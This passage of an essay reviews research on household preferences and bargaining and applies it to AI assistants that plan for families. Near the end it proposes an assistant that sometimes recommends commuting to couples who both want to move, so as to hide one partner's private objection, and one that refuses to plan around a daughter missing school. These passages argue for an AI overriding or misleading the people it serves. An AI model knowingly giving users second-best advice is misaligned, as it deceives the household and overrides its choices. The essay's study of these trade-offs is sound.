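Both people also get the same car, so this experiment can't detect a coupling between one person's outcome and another's. We could adapt it by making each option a joint outcome. Ana and Ben's parents could compare AA with AB, and BB with BA, first separately and then together. In the version where the mother does all the school runs, the household values AA at 9 and AB at 10 − 3*w*, where *w* is her weight. If the parents jointly choose AA, we learn only that *w* is above a third. To measure *w* more closely, we would have to vary the options, for example by adding a longer drive to one of them.

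### One member or the whole household?

Interviewing two people costs more than interviewing one, so researchers often ask one person to answer for everybody. Beck, Rose and Hensher (2010) tested how well this works in *The accuracy of proxy responses in a stated choice setting*. They had people choose a car and then predict what another member of their household would choose. The predictions were right 60% to 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). If participants had assumed that the other person would make the same choice as them, they would have been right 52% of the time.

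On average across the sample, the predictions implied about the same willingness to pay for each feature as people's real choices did. A car maker estimating demand for air conditioning might therefore need only one respondent per household. But an assistant choosing a car for one couple can't rely on errors cancelling out across many couples.

Economists disagree about the right answer even when everyone is honest and well informed. Bateman and Munro (2006), in *Household versus Individual Valuation*, asked 121 couples whether they would pay more for their weekly food if it had less pesticide residue or less fat. They interviewed 70 couples together, and in the other 51 they interviewed one partner alone. These are the average amounts people would pay per week for a reduction of one percentage point:

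| | Women alone | Men alone | Couples together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide (share of foods testing positive) | 21p | 38p | 40p |
| Fat (share of energy in the diet) | 28p | 38p | 20p |

The couples gave the highest figure for pesticide and the lowest for fat. Adding the partners' figures predicts far too much for both. Averaging them predicts 30p for pesticide, which is too low, and 33p for fat, which is too high. Taking the lower figure works acceptably for fat but not for pesticide. Interviewing whoever does the shopping didn't solve the problem either.

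This is limited evidence that couples want something different from both partners. The couples' figure for pesticide (40p) doesn't differ significantly from the men's (38p), and their figure for fat (20p) doesn't differ significantly from the women's (28p), so couples may have followed the man on one question and the woman on the other. The people interviewed alone came from different couples, so we can't check whether any particular couple departed from what its members wanted. Bateman and Munro don't claim that the joint answers are the right ones, since many households leave such decisions to one person.

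In *Asking for Individual or Household Willingness to Pay for Environmental Goods?*, Lindhjem and Navrud (2010) object to this way of measuring a household's value because it assumes that a couple can reach agreement during a survey. They also point out that the people Bateman and Munro surveyed alone were already answering for their households. Adding the man's answer to the woman's would then count the household twice, so the failure of the adding rule is weak evidence about whether *personal* values add up.

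Their own survey asked Norwegians how much extra tax they would pay each year to double the share of productive forest under protection, from 1.4% to 2.8%. Everyone answered once for themselves and once for their household, but in different orders. The averages leave out people who lived alone, said zero or didn't know:

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 239 people asked about the household first | Household: €172 | Personal: €147 |
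| 234 people asked about themselves first | Personal: €154 | Household: €237 |

The two first answers, €172 and €154, are too close to tell apart statistically. That fits a household that pools its income, where it shouldn't matter whose money the question mentions. But people who answered both questions gave clearly higher figures for the household, which doesn't fit with pooling.

A rival theory, based on the collective model, predicts that household answers will on average equal personal answers multiplied by the number of adults. For the people asked about themselves first, that multiplication gives €387, more than twice the €172 that the other group gave for their households. If protecting the forest cost €250 per household, it would be worth the money according to the first figure but not the second.

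The order of the questions is a problem for both theories. Respondents offered €172 for their household when that question came first and €237 when it came second. Someone who had already settled on a household figure would give it in either position. But a respondent who has just offered €154 for herself may feel that her household ought to offer more. At least some respondents seem to have worked out what their household wanted while filling in the survey.

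### Reacting to proposals

People also find it hard to state limits in the abstract. *Optimization Meets Participation* (Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo) reports that those planning San Francisco's school zones often couldn't say precisely how strict a constraint should be without tools that showed them what was possible. An AI planner could show people this in conversation by offering a plan, listening to their complaints and offering another.

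Drossman and colleagues tested this on their simplified San Francisco timetable, which has ten schools and three possible start times, giving 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. One language model acted as the planner and another played a parent, principal, administrator or transport coordinator. Each simulated person had a utility function with three parts: the start time at one school, whether too many students started at once, and whether the average school's hours changed too much. The planner could not see this function, so the simulated person would complain that mornings were difficult rather than state the weights.

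There were 436 simulated people and eight versions of the planner, which made 3,488 conversations. These are the results for the best-designed planner using GPT-4.1:

| | Reached the person's best schedule | Average score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting schedule, before any request | 8.3% | 0.56 |
| One message and one reply | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| The same, with the person told to share everything | 26.3% | 0.75 |
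| Full conversation | 65.1% | 0.93 |

Telling people to share everything at the start closed only a small part of the gap. Drossman and colleagues conclude that people discover what matters to them by seeing proposals. For instance, a principal might ask for a later start and notice only in the next proposal that too many students start at once.

Another part of the gain may come from more attempts. The planner ran its optimisation about six times in an average conversation, and the researchers counted the best schedule found at any point. If six attempts each had an independent 16.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 67% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but repeated tries could still matter a great deal. A fairer test would let the planner offer six schedules after a single message. Unlike real parents, the simulated people also had a tool that told them whether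 a schedule was the best they could get.

The design of the planner mattered too. A general-purpose planner with no instructions about the district found the best schedule 31.4% of the time. One that was given information about the problem but wrote its own code reached 54.8%, and it sometimes broke the model without anyone noticing. In one conversation it offered to leave some schools without a start time, and the simulated principal agreed. The best planner avoided such mistakes because it had only four tools, which let it fix or forbid a start time for a school, change the importance of an objective, cap an objective, or remove a constraint.

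In the Boston example, those tools would not let Ana and Ben's parents express their preference about the timetable. The parents would welcome a later finish at Ana's school or an earlier one at Ben's, but not both. The planner could fix one school's hours, but it could not record "not both" and leave the choice between the two changes to the optimisation. A fifth tool for pairs of schools would solve this.

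No simulated person needed that tool, because each was one decision-maker whose utility function mentioned only one school's start time by name. The study therefore didn't test a parent with children at two schools, or two parents who disagree, and Drossman and colleagues leave interactions between decision-makers to later work. Joint elicitation from a household would also need a different measure of success. Researchers can check whether the planner found the best schedule for one utility function, but a household with two parents has no best schedule until each parent's preferences are given a weight.

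### Finding a preference or making one

A family can work out what it prefers by talking, and an AI system can help with that conversation. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system for small groups discussing public questions. Each member privately writes an opinion. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, a reward model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses those rankings to choose one. The members then criticise that statement and the system revises it.

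Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, by 56% to 44% in the main comparison. Group members' views often moved closer together after the discussion.

The method suits couplings in one respect, because people judge a whole statement, which can include a rule about keeping the children at the same school. Separate ratings for each child could never produce such a rule. But a statement can also win support by being vague. All four people in the holiday example might endorse "We want a week that works for everyone" without choosing a week. For a household, the system would have to end with a choice between joint outcomes. Most participants were also strangers to one another, so they could disagree without having to live together afterwards.

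When a group's members agree at the end of such a discussion, they may have discovered a preference they already had or formed one along the way. The simulated timetable could only involve discovery, because the researchers wrote the utility functions in advance. Real families have no prewritten functions to check their agreement against. Whether a family discovered or formed its preference depends on whether the gap in its ranking, in the first section's terms, had one resolution or several.

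One way to test whether a mediator is influencing a group's choice is to vary something that shouldn't matter. Suppose 200 families are undecided between A and B, and a mediator opens with A for a randomly chosen half and with B for the rest. If 70 of the first hundred choose A but only 40 of the second hundred do, the opening decided the choice for roughly 30% of families. Those families could have settled on either option, and the mediator helped determine which. The same test could vary the order in which people speak or the model that drafts the statements.

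Equal results wouldn't prove that the preference existed beforehand, since discussion could push every family in the same direction, as it may have pushed the Norfolk couples towards caution. Researchers would need each member to rank the joint outcomes privately before the discussion, just after it and a few weeks later, and a comparison group that gets the same facts without the discussion. If fathers in both groups change their rankings on learning how long the school run takes, they have learned something about the options. If only the fathers who talked to the mothers change theirs, they may have been persuaded or may have given in, and their later private rankings could help to show which.

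A preference that a family forms by talking can still be a good guide to what it wants. People decide to have children or move abroad this way, and these decisions are still regarded as their own, even if they hadn't made them a month earlier. But if the first proposal can decide the outcome, whoever writes it has influence over the family. An assistant could reduce that influence by presenting AA and BB together, in random order, and asking each parent privately before either hears the other's answer.

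## Who can lose when a household's preference is served?

An assistant can limit its own influence by presenting options in random order, but this doesn't remove the greater influence that one family member may already have. If a husband usually gets his way, a system that learns from the couple's past choices will learn mostly what he wants, and will then book, buy and schedule to suit him. The objection is that such a system would entrench his power, even if its designers sincerely believe that it serves the household.

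Governments face a similar problem. Universal Credit, a British means-tested benefit, assesses a couple's resources and needs together, according to the Women's Budget Group's *Distribution of Money* (2021). A woman with no income may get nothing because her partner earns too much, even if he shares little of his income with her. The briefing cites a 2010 EU study suggesting that about 30% of couples don't fully pool their income.

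### Agreement or domination?

Suppose a husband is offered a job in another city. The couple can stay where they are, he can live there during the week and come home at weekends, or they can both move, which would cost his wife her job:

| Joint outcome | His utility | Her utility | Total with equal weights | Total if his weight is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Commute | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
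| Move | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8.4 |

With Pareto weights of 0.5 each, the couple chooses commuting. They choose moving instead once his weight passes about 0.56.

Another couple gets the same offer. The husband's utilities are the same, but this wife likes the new city and values staying at 4, commuting at 5 and moving at 9. They move whatever the weights are. An observer who sees only that both couples moved can't tell which wife wanted to move.

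Confusing the two matters for the next decision. Suppose the first wife later wants to take a course. Taking it is worth 8 to her and 3 to her husband, and not taking it is worth 2 to her and 5 to him. With equal weights, taking the course scores higher, 5.5 to 3.5. If his weight is 0.8 and hers is 0.2, it scores lower, 4 to 4.4. A system that had learned these unequal weights from the couple's earlier choices would advise against the course, and without the course she may never earn enough to have more say.

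This is a prediction from household economics. The evidence below comes from families making decisions without AI.

### Sen's cooperative conflicts

The members of a household gain by cooperating, but they disagree about how to divide the gains. The economist Amartya Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, calls this a cooperative conflict. Sen starts from John Nash's model of bargaining, in which the outcome depends on what each person would have if cooperation broke down. Say a couple has 100 a week to spend together, but if they separated he would have 40 and she would have 20. If his share is *x*, Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains:

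(*x* − 40) × (100 − *x* − 20)

He gets 60 and she gets 40. If she could have 40 on her own, they would each get 50. Her prospects outside the marriage affect her share within it, even if the couple never separates.

Sen also argues that people get a worse deal if they attach less value to their own well-being, and a better one if their family thinks they contribute more. Families tend to judge contributions by the money someone brings in, not by hours worked, so a woman who cooks and looks after the children all day may seem to contribute little. The effects build up over time, because whoever does well in one round may get more education or a better job, which strengthens their position in the next.

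Some scholars argued that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer for her family. They doubted that the idea of personal welfare made sense in such a society. Sen replies that hunger and illness harm a woman whether or not she thinks of her interests as separate from her family's. People's perceptions can also change, for example when women take paid work. In Sen's view, inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived".

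People's reported preferences may not reflect their well-being, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on those reports. Suppose the first wife has come to believe that a good wife follows her husband. She rates staying at 4, commuting at 5 and moving at 6, although moving would still be worst for her well-being. Both partners now put moving first, so giving her ratings more weight won't change the result. She might give the same ratings even in a private interview.

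Sen cites differences within India as evidence that earnings matter. In Punjab and Haryana, where women did little paid work outside the home, there were 0.88 and 0.87 females per male. In four southern states, where women earned more outside the home, the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.03. The pattern fits the theory, but the states differ in other ways that could affect women's survival.

### Paying mothers and grandmothers

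Changes in benefits offer a better test, because they can shift money between family members who didn't ask for the change. In the late 1970s Britain replaced a tax reduction that mostly went to fathers with a direct payment to mothers. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) compared family spending before and after the change and found a shift from men's clothing towards women's and children's, as Fisher explains in *British Tax Credit Simplification, the Intra-household Distribution of Income and Family Consumption* (2014). If families pooled their income, no such shift would be expected.

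The original study had no comparison group. Hotchkiss (2005), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found that childless couples also began spending relatively more on women's clothing, although the reform didn't affect them. Something else may have caused at least part of the shift. Ward-Batts (2008) studied a wider range of goods and found that families with children spent more on toys and pocket money and less on cigars and pipe tobacco. Childless couples showed no similar changes, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation.

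Fisher studied a second British reform, in 2003, which moved payments for children in low-income families from the main earner's wages to the main carer. Compared with middle-income families, these couples spent more on toys and musical instruments and less on gambling. But the strongest effects were on things the whole family shared. The couples spent more on the home and less on holidays, so Fisher could not tell whether the children were better off overall.

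South Africa's old-age pension involved much larger sums. By 1993 most black women over 60 and men over 65 received it. It usually paid 370 rand a month, about twice the median income per person in rural areas. More than a quarter of black children under five lived with a pensioner. In *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, Duflo (2003) used a survey of 9,000 households to compare children living with someone old enough for the pension to those living with someone nearly old enough.

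Living with a woman eligible for the pension raised girls' weight for their height by 0.61 standard deviations. Some eligible women didn't draw the pension, so Duflo estimated the effect of receiving it at 1.19 standard deviations. The estimate for boys was about half as large and not statistically significant, and men's pensions had no significant effect on girls or boys. Duflo also used height, which reflects a child's nutrition since birth, to compare younger children, who had lived with the expanded pension all their lives, with older ones. This gave an effect of 1.16 standard deviations for girls.

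The difference between grandmothers and grandfathers is less certain than these figures suggest. For girls' weight, the p-value was 0.11, meaning that if the pensioner's sex made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine.

Later surveys returned to the same South African families several times. In *The effect of old age pensions on child deprivation*, van Biljon (2017) pooled all the results and again found that girls living with an eligible woman were heavier for their height, by 0.42 standard deviations. But comparing the same girls before and after a woman in their home began drawing a pension gave an effect of −0.002 (standard error 0.27). That makes an effect as large as Duflo's unlikely, but 0.42 is still possible. The 2,210 measurements came from 1,860 girls, so at most 350 girls were measured more than once, and only they could show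 a change.

Researchers have also chosen at random which parent gets the money. *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?* (Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in Morocco of small payments labelled as support for education. School participation rose a lot, but paying mothers instead of fathers made almost no difference. A GlobalDev article reports that most such trials, including those in Burkina Faso and Kenya, found no difference in spending on children, but that North Macedonia was an exception.

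These results are evidence against the assumption that mothers will always spend more on children, but weaker evidence that no one in the household loses out. A mother and father may agree about school and still disagree about whether she should have a job, and a small payment may not change who decides. Some of these couples may also have been fairly equal to begin with, as Undurraga, Zycherman and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Gender targeting of unconditional income transfers and child nutritional status*, which reports a trial in the Bolivian Amazon.

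### Paying to decide for oneself

People may want to make their own decisions even when someone else would choose the same thing for them. *Intrahousehold Consumption Allocation and Demand for Agency* (Afzal et al., 2021) reports tests of this in Pakistan. In the first of its experiments, 336 men and women each chose a juice for themselves and one for a partner in another room, who was either a relative or a stranger. A coin toss would decide whether they drank their own choice or their partner's, but they could avoid the toss by accepting half a glass of the juice they had chosen for themselves. About 23% took the half glass.

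In the second experiment, 358 married couples chose food and drink, again for themselves and for a partner who was sometimes a stranger. They could pay 5, 20 or 50 rupees to get their own choice instead of their partner's, and 26% did. The researchers then revealed what the partner had picked and asked again. This time, 11% of people whose partner had picked exactly what they wanted still paid, compared with 17% of those whose partner had picked something else.

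People had good reason not to trust their partners' choices. They guessed their spouse's tastes no better than those of a stranger of the opposite sex. Even when the researchers told them their spouse's favourite food, only 74% of men and 62% of women chose it for them.

A third experiment offered families a leather purse, wallet or pencil case. 77% of women gave up 50 rupees to make sure they got the item they had chosen, and 61% gave up 200. Yet only 28% thought their husband had chosen something different. Afzal and colleagues suggest that women with little say at home had a pent-up demand for making decisions. But in the laboratory, women with more autonomy at home were just as keen to decide. The researchers also acknowledge that a woman who expects to hand her cash to her husband loses little by spending it.

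An assistant meant to avoid conflict by predicting what everyone wants could order the right lunch for all of the 11% and still take away something they would pay to keep.

### When individual treatment does harm

Treating family members only as individuals can also harm them. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from their agency, which includes goals they pursue for other people. A woman caring for a husband with dementia may know that it is damaging her health and still want to do it. An assistant that considered only well-being would keep recommending a nursing home for him, and it might tell the couple who keep up their Sunday lunches to stay in bed instead.

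A person can freely choose to let someone else decide. According to Afzal and colleagues, a wife might defer to her husband because she knows that he likes to be in control, has accepted a social norm or is afraid of him. An assistant that sees only that she defers can't tell which reason applies. It also shouldn't assume that every husband will resist sharing control. In the experiment with leather goods, 31% of husbands thought their wives wanted a different item, but only 16 men refused to let their wives choose.

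To treat people as individuals, a system also needs information about each of them, and revealing it can cause harm. Afzal and colleagues kept participants' choices secret from their partners to protect them from retribution. Openness doesn't always improve cooperation, but it can. Kebede, Tarazona and colleagues (2013), in *Intra-household efficiency*, report on the 1,200 Ethiopian couples who could put money into a common pot that grew by half. When both spouses received the same amount and shared the pot equally, telling each what the other had received raised average contributions from 62% to 70% for men and from 59% to 69% for women.

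In another version, only the husband received money and the wife divided the pot. Husbands contributed 66% of the money when their wives didn't know how much they had received, but 49% when their wives knew. Only 40 couples played the version in which the wife knew. The researchers also didn't run every version in every region, so local differences may explain some of the drop.

### Comparing the safeguards

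A private channel lets each member tell the assistant what they want without the others hearing. It helps people who are afraid to speak, but not those who have learned to want little. In a couple, the assistant's recommendation can also reveal what one partner said privately. If a husband asks to move and the assistant recommends commuting, he can guess what his wife said.

The assistant could make it harder for a husband to infer that his wife objected by sometimes recommending commuting even when both partners want to move. Suppose half of wives object to moving, and the assistant recommends commuting to all of those couples and to 30% of the others. A husband who gets this recommendation can then be only 77% sure that his wife objected (0.5 ÷ 0.65). But that may be enough for a violent man to act on, and some couples who agree on moving would get advice that the assistant knows is second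 best.

A veto lets a member block a change without persuading anyone. But if either partner has one, the first couple stays where it is, which is the worst outcome for the husband. In a home where the wife has already given up work, the same rule would let her husband block her return. People may also be reluctant to use a veto, just as the 83% were reluctant to overrule a choice they didn't like, even when they could do so in private and for a small fee.

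Asking people in advance which decisions they want to keep for themselves may work better. In the food and drink experiment, 48% of people would have got what they wanted if nobody had paid. The share rose to 62% when they decided whether to pay before seeing their partner's choice, but only to 56% when they decided afterwards.

A guaranteed minimum avoids the veto's bias towards the status quo. If no outcome may give either partner less than 5, the first couple can neither stay nor move, so they choose commuting whatever the weights. This rule requires honest answers and utilities that can be compared between people. If the wife rates moving at 6 because she thinks she ought to follow her husband, moving meets the minimum. Sen's emphasis on health, nutrition and education suggests a more reliable minimum, based on whether each person has enough food, sleep and medical care.

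Better options outside a household strengthen a person's bargaining position within it. ODI's *The impact of cash transfers on women and girls* (2017) concludes that cash transfers can give women more say in decisions and reduce physical abuse by their partners. An assistant can't provide an income, but it can point out that a plan would leave one partner without her job or savings. Its developer can also let each person keep their own calendar and records if they leave the household.

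However, strengthening one member's position may weaken another's. In van Biljon's data, when a woman began drawing a pension, the other adults under 60 in her household, some of them younger women, became 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to be the main decision-maker.

Children need a different kind of protection, since they can't leave home and may not know what is good for them. Suppose two parents want their 13-year-old daughter to miss school and look after her little brother so that they can both work. She may agree because she thinks it is her duty, and then she wouldn't object in a private conversation or use a veto. The assistant could instead treat her schooling as a fixed constraint and let the parents choose the school.

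Limits on serving a household's preference should be narrow, because families reasonably disagree about religion, chores and bedtimes. Limits that protect school attendance, medical care and physical safety are easier to defend, since the law in many countries already protects these. An assistant that refuses to plan around a daughter's absence from school takes little away from the family. Reporting her parents to the authorities would be a much bigger step, and a mistaken report could harm her too.
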